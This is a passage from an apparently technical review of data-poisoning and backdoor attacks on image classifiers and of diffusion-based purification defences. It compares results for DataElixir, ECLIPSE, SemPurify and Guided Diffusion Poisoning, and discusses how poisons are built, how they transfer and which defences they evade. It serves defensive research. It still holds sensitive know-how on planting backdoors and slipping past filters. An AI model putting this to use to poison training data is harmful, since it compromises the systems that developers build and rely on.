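| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

At ā_t = 0.9 the noise hides a change to a single pixel, but the brighter block is still easy to detect. Hiding the block takes far more noise, which also hides the details of the picture. The reverse steps would replace them with generated details, which could turn a speed-limit sign into a different sign.

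Nie and colleagues prove part of this. As the noise grows, the distributions of clean and altered images move steadily closer together, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. But the theorem gives no rate, and it holds for any change at all, including one that replaces a cat with a dog. A second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean one:

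‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

γ grows with the noise level, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on it. The limit is lowest at γ = 0, when the defender does nothing and the hidden change remains intact. Neither theorem gives the best noise level, so defenders have to find it by experiment.

The arithmetic suggests that a signal carried by the larger structure of an image might survive purification, but this still needs to be tested. The table shows only that the information is still present in the noisy copy. The reverse steps then pull the image towards what the diffusion model learned from its own training images, so a broad pattern might stay if it looks like ordinary scenery but disappear if it rarely occurs in photographs.

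*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image from an adversarial example. They mostly smooth the adversarial change into a weaker one. Diffusion purifiers also altered clean images much more than blurring or JPEG compression did.

### Cleaning training data and cleaning test inputs

DiffPure cleans test inputs to a classifier that is already trained, and it only has to disrupt the attacker's signal in the image it is cleaning. If it fails on one image in a hundred, the attacker succeeds in about one attempt in a hundred.

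If a purifier misses one in ten poisons in a training set, those may together be enough to plant a backdoor that works most of the time. Purifying an image also doesn't correct its label. Removing the sticker from a stop sign labelled "speed limit" leaves a clean stop sign with the wrong label. This isn't a problem with clean-label poisons, which become ordinary training images once the signal is gone.

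Whether a purifier helps at test time also depends on the attack's aim. It can keep a backdoor from activating by removing the trigger from the image. In targeted poisoning, the chosen test image is an unaltered photograph with nothing to remove, so the defender has to clean the training data.

### DataElixir

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, adapted diffusion purification to training sets. Their method uses a filter to look for poisoned images and a purifier to rewrite only those it finds.

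The defender first trains a classifier on the untrusted data, and the classifier learns the backdoor. Each training image then goes through five rounds of adding and removing noise, with 150 reverse steps per round. The method keeps the last ten intermediate images from each round, giving 50 candidates, and the backdoored classifier labels them all.

Suppose a poisoned image shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker and is labelled "speed limit". The classifier outputs "speed limit" while the sticker remains and "stop" once it is gone. DataElixir checks for this change by counting how often the second most common label appears in the candidate set. If it appears at least five times, the image is suspicious. If it appears less often and the candidates agree with the original label, the image counts as benign. If they agree on a different label, the image counts as poisoned, presumably because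 the first round already removed the trigger.

The next step is to identify the attacker's target class. Some clean images are also anomalies because the noise damages them too much, but they are spread thinly over all classes. The target class has more anomalies, and the labels in their candidate sets are more mixed, because the attacker took the images from many classes. An outlier test on these two differences gave the target class an average score of 5.43 on CIFAR-10, against a cut-off of 2. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, no class scored above 1.70.

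DataElixir then replaces each anomalous image in the target class with a candidate that differs clearly from the original, on the reasoning that a large difference means the trigger is gone. For the poisoned images, it uses the label the candidates agree on. For the suspicious ones, it trains a new classifier on the data cleaned so far and accepts that classifier's label where it matches the most common label in the candidate set. It adds these images to the training data, and the improved classifier labels the rest.

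Zhou and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks, usually with 10% of the training set poisoned. The table gives averages over the attacks they ran on each dataset.

| Dataset | Defence | Poisons found | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DataElixir | 97.92% | 1.27% | 93.35% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 60.90% | 6.99% | 90.54% | 78.76% |
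| CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering | 48.51% | 48.73% | 88.99% | 86.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DataElixir | 97.71% | 0.15% | 65.73% | 0.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Spectral signatures | 92.64% | 0.72% | 65.53% | 53.19% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Activation clustering | 35.61% | 35.75% | 61.67% | 97.91% |

DataElixir's own results are strong, but the comparison on CIFAR-10 overstates its advantage over the two older filters. With 10% of that training set poisoned, about half of the target class is poison, and Tamang found that both filters fail at that share. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training set with BadNets, the standard small-patch attack, DataElixir kept attack success at or below 0.73%. That was the smallest share they tested, and it still amounts to 500 images.

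A plain purifier achieved little in their ablation, which removed parts of the method. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, a single pass of adding and removing noise found 40.52% of the poisons, and the attack still succeeded 98.44% of the time. A simple vote over the labels in each candidate set found 89.48%, but the attack still succeeded 63.63% of the time. The vote missed about 526 of the 5,000 poisons, and those missed poisons made up roughly 1% of the training set. The full method found 99.40% of the poisons and cut attack success to 0.73%.

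Earlier work on test inputs gave some support for repeated passes. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) argued that a later pass could remove what an earlier one had left. In DataElixir, fewer rounds or less noise let more triggers through, while more noise damaged more clean images and lowered accuracy, as expected from the trade-off.

DataElixir's design is weak against clean-label poison because it looks for images whose label changes once the signal is removed, and a clean-label poison should keep its label. The method would then count the image as benign and put the original, signal included, into the cleaned training set. The tests included one clean-label attack, on CIFAR-10. DataElixir found 92.80% of its poisons and reduced attack success from 98.98% to 1.91%. However, that attack alters its images to resemble another class, which could make their labels change,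 so the result may not hold for other clean-label attacks. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) later tested DataElixir on a signal inserted during image generation, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time on all three datasets.

DataElixir worked even with a diffusion model trained only on photographs of faces. It kept attack success at or below 1.36% for the five attacks Zhou and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy fell to around 90%. When they used a diffusion model trained on data poisoned with BadNets, DataElixir still worked against four other attacks but failed against BadNets, with 99.76% attack success. The model had probably learned the BadNets patch as a normal part of images and therefore restored it along with everything else.

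### ECLIPSE and broad patterns

The best evidence on whether broad signals survive comes from availability poisoning, which is meant to ruin the whole classifier. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that add a faint perturbation to every training image and keep the labels correct. A classifier trained on such data learns the perturbations instead of the objects and does badly on normal photographs, so higher test accuracy means a better defence.

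Earlier diffusion purifiers for this problem assumed that the defender had a large clean dataset, but a defender with one would have little reason to use the poisoned data. ECLIPSE needs clean images equal to only 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Wang and colleagues duplicate these images several times and train a diffusion model on them from scratch. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotating, worked less well than duplication against some attacks, perhaps because it changes the distribution the model has to learn.

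After the diffusion pass, ECLIPSE turns each image grey with 40% probability and adds a little fresh noise. Wang and colleagues added these steps because noise absorbs fine, grainy perturbations much faster than broad, smooth ones. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven attacks, listed by abbreviation. An eighth attack hardly lowered accuracy even without a defence.

| Attack | Type of pattern | No defence | Diffusion alone | Grey conversion alone | Full ECLIPSE |
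|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Broad | 17.58% | 27.45% | 78.69% | 82.80% |
| REM | Broad | 27.34% | 35.74% | 67.05% | 82.72% |
| LSP | Broad | 24.48% | 39.93% | 68.19% | 84.58% |
| SEP | Fine but robust | 9.01% | 44.97% | 7.53% | 82.85% |
| TAP | Fine | 26.16% | 86.63% | 30.95% | 86.13% |
| URP | Fine | 16.80% | 86.86% | 58.70% | 86.98% |
| AR | Fine | 10.59% | 83.98% | 37.63% | 87.32% |

Diffusion alone removed nearly all the harm from three of the fine patterns but left the broad ones largely effective. Converting images to grey worked far better than diffusion against the broad patterns, which mostly affect colour. Wang and colleagues found that what remained of the SEP perturbation after diffusion closely resembled the features of the clean images.

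These results support the hypothesis that larger structure survives purification, with some reservations. All the perturbations were faint, and none was part of a natural scene. The attacker also poisoned every image, so the results don't show what would happen if only 50 of 50,000 images were poisoned. The figures for diffusion alone are identical, to two decimal places, to those that Wang and colleagues report for an earlier purifier called AVATAR, so it is unclear which diffusion model produced them.

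Across nine attacks, including one designed against ECLIPSE, the full method raised average accuracy from 27.17% to 83.69%. However, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 90.43%. The choice of noise level also involved a trade-off. With half the usual number of noise steps, accuracy under SEP dropped to 55.07%. With one and a half times as many, it rose to 83.99%, but accuracy under AR fell by three percentage points.

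Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECLIPSE works less well against unbounded perturbations that blur or filter the image. They attribute this to a general limit of diffusion purification, which they say can only remove bounded changes.

### PureGen, PureVQ-GAN and the JPEG baseline

ECLIPSE deals with attacks on overall accuracy, while *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses purification against poisons with narrower aims. It cleans the training set with a diffusion model, an energy-based model, or both. An energy-based model gives each image a number that is lower for more plausible images. The energy-based purifier changes the image in many small, slightly random steps that tend to lower this number. Bhat and colleagues report that PureGen keeps its performance even if the purifier's own training data contains poison or consists of a different kind of image.

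Both versions are slow because each image needs hundreds of steps. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, replaces these steps with a single pass. One network divides a 32×32 image into an 8×8 grid and represents each cell with the closest match from a codebook of 512 learned entries. A second network rebuilds the image from these entries. A faint perturbation should disappear because the codebook has no entry for it. A third network, trained to tell real images from rebuilt ones, keeps the results sharp.

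Branch and colleagues compared the purifiers on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope are targeted attacks without a trigger, and Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor. Each cell gives attack success, followed by clean accuracy.

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00% / 94.84% | 43.95% / 94.89% | 46.00% / 89.84% |
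| JPEG compression | 0.00% / 90.00% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 0.00% / 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00% / 90.93% | 1.64% / 90.99% | 0.00% / 91.53% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00% / 92.98% | 1.39% / 92.92% | 0.00% / 87.52% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00% / 92.80% | 1.64% / 94.61% | 0.00% / 91.43% |

All three purifiers stopped the attacks almost entirely, but so did JPEG compression, which requires no training. PureVQ-GAN adds one to three points of clean accuracy over JPEG. ECLIPSE's comparison also included a JPEG defence, which averaged 79.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ECLIPSE's 83.69%. The two were nearly level on ImageNet.

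If JPEG compression can destroy a poison, its signal probably depends on fine detail, and almost any purifier should remove it. The table therefore cannot show which of these purifiers would work best against a sturdier poison. The Narcissus results are harder still to interpret because Branch and colleagues describe purifying test images as well as training images, which could remove the trigger even if the classifier had learned the backdoor.

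PureVQ-GAN also trained on the poisoned dataset and still worked, whereas DataElixir became useless against BadNets when it used a diffusion model trained on BadNets data. The type of poison may explain the difference. BadNets stamps the same visible patch on many images, which a generative model can easily learn. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope hide faint perturbations in 1% of the images, so there is much less of a pattern to learn.

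### SemPurify and cleaning at test time

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) cleans test inputs and leaves the backdoored model unchanged. The method first runs an image-tagging model, which produces words such as "church" and "tower" and a more detailed numerical description of the image. It then blurs the image to break up any trigger. Finally, a version of Stable Diffusion restores the picture from the blurred copy, guided by the tags and the numerical description.

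The researchers trained classifiers on data that was 5% poisoned and tested five backdoors, with triggers that included patches, blended patterns and slight warping. They compared SemPurify with several other purifiers, including ZIP, which also degrades an image and restores it with a diffusion model, and SampDetox, which applies stronger noise where a trigger seems likely. They used DataElixir on test inputs only. Each cell below gives average attack success, followed by the share of triggered images that the classifier labelled correctly after cleaning. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and Imagenette contains larger photographs in ten classes.

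| Purifier | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 2.73% / 71.71% | 6.77% / 75.29% | 6.61% / 78.79% |
| DataElixir | 1.32% / 68.94% | 13.62% / 34.34% | 34.37% / 55.73% |
| SampDetox | 0.90% / 74.45% | 5.27% / 46.98% | 29.44% / 59.05% |
| SemPurify | 1.19% / 85.00% | 2.35% / 85.76% | 3.18% / 82.57% |

The second figure in each cell matters because a purifier can stop the attack and still ruin the image. On traffic signs, DataElixir reduced attack success to 13.62%, but the classifier recognised only about a third of the purified signs. For a car, misreading a stop sign as any other sign may be no better than misreading it as the attacker intended. SemPurify did much better on this measure, though it lowered accuracy on clean traffic signs from 98.08% to 90.81%.

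DataElixir's results also varied with the dataset. Attacks using a blended noise pattern succeeded 0.97% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 96.66% of the time on Imagenette. Yu and colleagues explain that DataElixir leaves an image unchanged when it detects no trigger, so any trigger it misses stays in the image. These results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' figures, which come from cleaning a training set and don't include Imagenette.

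Yu and colleagues tested a signal in larger structure by blending a faint cartoon elephant into Imagenette photographs as a trigger, then varied the information that guided the restoration. With tags alone, attack success was 0.31%, but the classifier recognised only 60.22% of the cleaned images. With the numerical description alone, recognition rose to 72.58% and attack success to 6.96%. The description restored more of the picture than the tags did, but it also seems to have brought back more of the elephant. Adding the tags to the description raised recognition to 77.65% and lowered attack success to 6.11%. Attack success stayed low in every version, so this recognisable trigger did not defeat the purifier.

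Speed may determine which of these methods a developer can use. On one high-end graphics processor, SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per 256×256 image and DataElixir took 15.3 seconds. At those rates, a million images would take about six days with SemPurify and 177 days with DataElixir. Several processors could share the work, but the amount of computation would still be a serious obstacle for a dataset scraped from the web.

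### Trigger amplification

The purifiers above use a diffusion model that the defender hopes is clean. Pan and colleagues asked what a defender could learn from a diffusion model trained on the suspect data. In the garbage-truck experiment, 73.4% of the images generated for the attacker's prompt contained the trigger, although only 10% of the training set was poisoned. They call this trigger amplification.

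The jump is smaller than those two figures suggest. The dataset has ten classes, and the attacker captioned all the poisoned images as garbage trucks. If the classes are of similar size, about half of the images with that caption already carried the trigger. The model therefore raised the share from about half to nearly three quarters. Pan and colleagues also compare by caption and find an increase at every poison rate they show.

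More triggers should make the poisoning easier to detect. The researchers ran three existing detectors, including STRIP, on the training images and then on the same number of generated images. All three did better on the generated images in every test, across two kinds of trigger, three poison rates and three datasets. The largest gain raised one detector's AUROC from 0.551 to 0.803, and the smallest raised another's from 0.795 to 0.796. A positive result suggests that the dataset is poisoned, but the flagged images are generated, so the defender still has to find the poisoned images in the original data.

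A defender could also discard the original data and train the classifier on generated images. This can help at low poison rates. With 1% of the training set poisoned, most generated images with a trigger showed the right object, so their labels were correct. At 10%, most showed the wrong object. The table gives attack success for classifiers trained on each kind of data.

| Dataset and trigger | Poison, share of training set | Original data | Generated images |
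|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, first patch | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNette, first patch | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Caltech15, first patch | 1% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Caltech15, second patch | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, warping | 1% | 90.0% | 29.6% |

So a low poison rate did not guarantee success. Clean accuracy also fell by about two to eight points on ImageNette and nine to twelve on Caltech15.

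The idea looks less promising for clean-label poison. Pan and colleagues found amplification there too, but a clean-label backdoor consists of images that carry a trigger and the right label, so generating more of them could strengthen the attack. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) treats this route as a separate threat, describing an attack in which a compromised diffusion model passes a backdoor to classifiers that developers train on its images.

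### Which poisons the purifiers faced

The table lists what each method cleaned and what its tests included. The last column covers the poisons in the experiments described above.

| Method | What it cleans | Attacks in the tests | Any diffusion-generated poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Test inputs | Adversarial examples, no poisoning | No |
| DataElixir | Training set | Nine backdoors, one of them clean-label | Not in its developers' tests |
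| ECLIPSE | Training set | Eight availability attacks and one adaptive attack | No |
| PureGen | Training set | Two targeted attacks and one clean-label backdoor | No |
| PureVQ-GAN | Training set, with test inputs as well | The same three attacks | No |
| SemPurify | Test inputs | Five backdoors in classifiers, one in an image-text model and one in an image enlarger | No |
| Training on generated images | Replaces the training set | Backdoors with patches or warping | No |

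None of the developers' own tests used poison made with a diffusion model. If an attacker generates an image and then adds a fine perturbation, the JPEG results suggest that purification could remove most of the perturbation, but the generated image would remain. If that image carries part of the harmful signal, the purifier would have to remove natural-looking content produced by a diffusion model, and the purifier's own diffusion model may well restore it.

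## Experiments with poisons built on diffusion-generated images

The claim that diffusion-made poisons "bypass all 7 defenses" comes from the 2024 paper by Souri and colleagues, who call their method Guided Diffusion Poisoning (GDP). They presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and made their code public. Their experiments were on image classifiers, and no independent team appears to have replicated the results or tested newer defences against the attack.

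### Why the starting image matters

GDP builds on two older attacks from overlapping teams. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced a targeted attack based on gradient matching. A network learns by adjusting its parameters θ in small steps that reduce its error on the training images. If g is the gradient of that error and α the step size, one step changes the attacker's own loss roughly as follows:

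L_adv(θ − α·g) ≈ L_adv(θ) − α · ⟨∇L_adv(θ), g⟩

L_adv is low when the network gives the attacker's answer. The term in angle brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case each training step on the correct labels also moves the network towards the attacker's misclassification. Witches' Brew makes faint changes to correctly labelled images to produce this alignment. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The attacker can align the gradients only for a network they have trained themselves, so the attack relies on the alignment carrying over to the victim's network.

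Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, used the same idea for a backdoor. The trigger is a patch covering a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. It appears only on test images, and the training images carry only faint changes. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, choosing base images with a strong influence on training instead of random ones raised the attack success rate from 33.95% to 63.49%, and a further improvement raised it to 85.27%. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) also strengthens clean-label backdoors by selecting which natural images to poison, so an attacker can benefit from a better starting image without a generator.

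A dataset contains a limited number of good starting images, so GDP uses weakly guided diffusion to make new ones that are already close to effective poisons. An existing attack then adds its pixel changes to these images, and the attacker keeps the most promising results.

### Success without a defence

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16/255. The attacker knew that the victim would train a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope are older targeted attacks that rely on latent features.

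| Attack | Aim | 25 poisons (0.05% of training set) | 50 poisons (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | Targeted | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Targeted | 0% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew | Targeted | 0% | 20% |
| GDP | Targeted | 30% | 70% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | Backdoor | 0.85% | 0.98% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | Backdoor | 1.09% | 1.27% |
| Sleeper Agent | Backdoor | 13.44% | 29.11% |
| GDP | Backdoor | 35.28% | 47.71% |

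Overall accuracy did not fall in either GDP attack.

The older attacks look weak here partly because these experiments use so few poisons. With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, Witches' Brew succeeded about 90% of the time in Geiping and colleagues' tests. Sleeper Agent reached 49.76% with 100 poisons in its developers' 2021 tests, about the same as GDP with 50, so using generated images roughly halved the number of poisons needed for the backdoor.

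Souri and colleagues averaged the targeted results over only ten randomly chosen pairs of target image and poison class. Every targeted figure in the table is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that they trained one model per pair, and therefore that GDP succeeded seven times in ten and the older attack twice. If the two attacks were equally strong, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The better evidence for a real difference is that GDP beat the older attack in every comparison they report, including those on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs.

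| Poisons in ImageNet | Perturbation bound | Witches' Brew | GDP, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (about 0.004% of training set) | 8/255 | 0% | 40% |
| 100 (about 0.008%) | 8/255 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 (about 0.004%) | 16/255 | 0% | 50% |
| 100 (about 0.008%) | 16/255 | 20% | 80% |

The ImageNet backdoor was much weaker. With 100 poisons it succeeded 14.00% of the time, compared with 3.50% for Sleeper Agent.

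These budgets are tiny shares of the whole dataset, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 100 poisons make up about 8% of their class. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisons make up only 1% of their class. A filter that examines one class at a time would therefore have a larger share of poisons to detect on ImageNet. Souri and colleagues tested defences only on CIFAR-10.

Generated base images also improved weaker attacks. On a small network with a looser bound of 32/255, they raised Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 20% to 60% with 200 poisons, and Poison Frogs' from 10% to 30%. When the victim fine-tuned an existing model instead of training a new one, generated base images raised the Hidden-Trigger Backdoor's success rate from 1.54% to 17.58% with 50 poisons.

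It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. Souri and colleagues do not report testing unguided diffusion images, or natural images put through the same final selection. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports that existing clean-label backdoors are much weaker when an attacker applies them directly to generated images. That result concerns different attacks, but it suggests that the guidance or the selection matters more than using a generator.

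### When the attacker does not know the victim's network

An attacker who posts images on the web rarely knows which architecture the victim uses. Souri and colleagues made poisons with a ResNet-18 and trained other networks on them. The older attack in the table is Witches' Brew for targeted poisoning and Sleeper Agent for the backdoor.

| Victim's network | Aim | Poisons in CIFAR-10 | Older attack | GDP |
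|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 50 | 20.00% | 37.50% |
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 100 | 35.00% | 52.50% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Targeted | 100 | 0% | 13.75% |
| ResNet-34 | Backdoor | 50 | 15.74% | 39.64% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Backdoor | 50 | 9.20% | 13.24% |
| VGG11 | Backdoor | 50 | 11.20% | 12.62% |

The attack transferred fairly well to ResNet-34, a deeper version of the network the attacker had used. On the two less similar networks, GDP's backdoor success rate was at most about four percentage points higher than Sleeper Agent's. Making the poisons with a mixture of three architectures raised success on VGG11 to 19.30%, but lowered it on ResNet-18 from 47.71% to 24.16%.

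The attacker also needs a suitable diffusion model. Souri and colleagues used existing models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the same datasets they then poisoned. They list this as a limitation because training such a model requires a lot of computation and access to most of the victim's data. They leave open whether a general text-to-image model with a suitable prompt could replace it. Poisons from a general model might be easier to find, because they might differ more from the rest of the victim's dataset than images from a model trained on it should.

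### What human annotators saw

Souri and colleagues checked whether the generated images fit their labels by mixing 500 of them with 500 natural CIFAR-10 images and asking people to sort them into the ten classes. The annotators, who did not know which images were synthetic, chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones. One likely reason for the difference is that an image classifier had helped steer the generation towards typical examples of each class, whereas natural photographs include less typical ones.

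This is good evidence that the base images carry correct labels, but it doesn't establish that the finished poisons look normal. The annotators saw the images before the attack changed their pixels. Souri and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can detect a change of 16/255 more easily than a smaller one. The task was to name the object, and a person can recognise a ship while noticing that the picture looks grainy. Flaws may also be harder to notice in CIFAR-10's tiny images than in larger generated pictures.

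When Souri and colleagues generated base images from several classes for the same target image, all the results also shared some of the target's colours. Someone looking through a class might notice a few dozen pictures with similar colours, but would not know which target to compare them with. Nobody appears to have tested whether people or software can find the poisons this way.

### Results under the seven defences

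The backdoor tests used 50 poisons in CIFAR-10 and a bound of 16/255. The relative reduction is the share of the undefended success rate that each defence removed.

| Defence | Attack success | Relative reduction | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.71% | – | 92.15% |
| Spectral signatures | 16.21% | 66% | 90.13% |
| Augmentation (mixup) | 24.40% | 49% | 91.66% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 27.56% | 42% | 89.95% |
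| DP-SGD | 27.65% | 42% | 91.47% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 29.89% | 37% | 82.52% |
| STRIP | 39.21% | 18% | 91.96% |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.71% | 0% | 92.15% |

Augmentation offers the best trade-off, since it halved the attack's success and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Souri and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so the effect of combining augmentation with a filter is unknown.

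In the middle of the table, the figures for anti-backdoor learning, DP-SGD and neuron pruning lie within three points of each other, which is too close to rank these defences. Souri and colleagues give no error ranges for these averages of ten trials, but the standard error was 4.10 points in the 2021 tests of Sleeper Agent with the same number of poisons.

They tested three of the defences against the targeted attack, with the same budget and bound.

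| Defence | Targeted success | Relative reduction | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | 92.16% |
| Spectral signatures | 50% | 29% | 90.24% |
| DP-SGD | 50% | 29% | 91.34% |
| Augmentation (mixup) | 40% | 43% | 91.39% |

If each figure again stands for ten trained models, augmentation reduced the successes from seven to four. Even if augmentation did nothing, a difference at least that large would occur more than a third of the time. The attack clearly still works under all three defences, but the table can't show how much each one protects.

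Good evidence supports Souri and colleagues' choice of DP-SGD settings that preserve accuracy. In the 2021 tests, a setting strict enough to reduce Sleeper Agent's success rate to 13.14% also lowered clean accuracy to 70.00%. Geiping and colleagues found that reducing Witches' Brew's success rate below 15% with the same kind of defence lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. It is less clear that a stricter spectral filter would reduce accuracy too much, because Souri and colleagues report only one setting, which lowered it by two points.

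The choice of defences limits the claim more than their settings do. The seven defences tested include one filter and no purifier, although DiffPure dates from 2022 and DataElixir from 2023. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), released in the same month as the GDP paper, describes cleaning a training set with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which reduced the success rates of seven older clean-label attacks to 0–16%. Purification is therefore an obvious defence to try on GDP.

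### Potency and stealth

An attack is potent if it often succeeds with a given number of poisons and a given perturbation bound, and stealthy if a defender has trouble finding the poisons or the backdoor. A more potent attack can succeed more often under every defence without being stealthier, because it starts from a higher success rate. The defence tables don't include an older attack with the same budget as GDP, so they can't separate the effects of potency and stealth.

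The closest comparison comes from the 2021 paper, in which Souri and colleagues tested the same seven defences against Sleeper Agent, but with 500 poisons instead of 50. The table leaves out DP-SGD because the two papers used very different settings for it. For anti-backdoor learning and neuron pruning, the table uses the mildest setting from 2021.

| Defence | Sleeper Agent success, 500 poisons | Relative reduction, Sleeper Agent | Relative reduction, GDP with 50 poisons |
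|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 56% | 66% |
| Augmentation (mixup) | 69.75% | 18% | 49% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 70.72% | 17% | 42% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.03% | 40% | 37% |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 26% | 18% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.27% | 0% | 0% |

These results give little evidence that generated images made the attack stealthier. GDP lost clearly less effectiveness than Sleeper Agent only under STRIP, which checks test images rather than the generated ones, and it lost more under three other defences.

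GDP's larger losses may reflect its smaller poison budget, so they don't prove that it is easier to stop. An attack with more poisons than it needs can lose many of them with little drop in success. Halving Sleeper Agent's budget from 500 to 250 poisons lowered its success only from 85.27% to 72.48%, while halving it from 100 to 50 lowered success from 49.76% to 24.71%.

In Souri and colleagues' experiments, 25 GDP poisons succeeded 35.28% of the time without a defence, but 50 succeeded only 16.21% of the time after spectral-signature filtering. Souri and colleagues don't report how many poisons the filter caught, but it probably removed more than half of them, or else the strongest ones. The generated poisons therefore seem to have stood out in latent space despite looking natural.

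That appears to conflict with the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, which warns that clean-label poisons close to natural data defeat plain spectral filters. Experiments in *Wicked Oddities* support the warning. They tested its selection strategy with a striped trigger on 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. Activation clustering failed to detect the attack, while spectral signatures and SPECTRE discarded many clean images. Natural appearance alone doesn't explain these results, since spectral signatures was the most effective of the seven defences against GDP's backdoor.

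Some of GDP's stealth was already present in the attacks it builds on. In every 2021 experiment with Sleeper Agent, Neural Cleanse failed to flag the backdoored class. Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter on Witches' Brew, with 2,000 poisons among the 5,000 images of a CIFAR-10 class. When the filter discarded 500 images, it caught 248 poisons on average, compared with the 200 that random selection would have caught. None of those poisons came from a generator. The test was hard for the filter because poisons that make up 40% of a class are barely outliers.

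More potent poisons can still help an attacker stay hidden, because the attacker can use fewer of them or make fainter changes. GDP with 25 poisons did better than Sleeper Agent with 50. The next table shows the effect of fainter changes on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons.

| Perturbation bound | Witches' Brew | GDP, targeted | Sleeper Agent | GDP, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0% | 10% | 6.91% | 12.89% |
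| 12/255 | 0% | 40% | 13.58% | 25.58% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 70% | 29.11% | 47.71% |

GDP's backdoor did nearly as well with a perturbation limit of 12/255 as Sleeper Agent's did with 16/255. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate can therefore use generated images to gain stealth indirectly, because fainter changes are harder to see and a smaller share of poison is harder for a filter to find.

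In the same table, GDP's success falls steeply as the added pixel change shrinks, so on CIFAR-10 most of its effect seems to depend on that change rather than on the generated image underneath. Souri and colleagues report no result for the generated images alone. On ImageNet, the image may contribute more, since halving the limit on the pixel change with 100 poisons reduced targeted success only from 80% to 50%.

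In tests by Branch and colleagues, JPEG compression stopped the Gradient Matching attack, also known as Witches' Brew. GDP adds the same kind of pixel change to a different starting image. Compressing the GDP poisons before training would be an easy way to test how much harm the generated images cause by themselves, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

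## Experiments with hidden signals inserted during image generation

Guided Diffusion Poisoning (GDP) adds its pixel change after the diffusion model has finished the image. Other attacks insert the signal while the model is making the image, or tamper with the model so that it produces poison for anyone who uses it. Researchers have tested these attacks mostly against defences that inspect the trained model. Only one of the studies includes a purifier, and none reports results for a filter.

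### How the signal becomes part of the picture

Stable Diffusion compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, adds and removes noise there, and then expands the result into a full picture. An attacker can alter the grid partway through the denoising. The remaining steps complete the picture around the alteration, so the signal can end up in the edges, colours and textures of the objects, whereas a pixel change made afterwards is laid over a finished picture.

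A limit on the signal's size therefore applies to the compressed grid, and the usual perturbation bound of 16/255 per pixel value has no direct equivalent. The poisoned image is also not made from a finished clean one.

This weakens the assumption behind purifiers that the hidden signal is more fragile than the picture. A signal inserted partway through generation has already passed through denoising steps much like those of a diffusion purifier, so the parts that survived may well survive purification too. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends purification as one way to break the "delicate" link between clean-label poison and its target, but that advice is less useful if the link is not delicate.

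There is no obvious reason why latent-feature filters would fail when the signal is inserted during generation, because the classifier must still represent the signal to learn it.

### InvLBA against a purifier

Developers with few photographs sometimes add generated variations of them to the training set, which is called generative data augmentation. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes InvLBA, a backdoor attack on this practice. The attacker controls the augmentation, inserts the same signal into some of the generated images of one class, and leaves their labels correct. At test time, the classifier should assign any image carrying the signal to that class.

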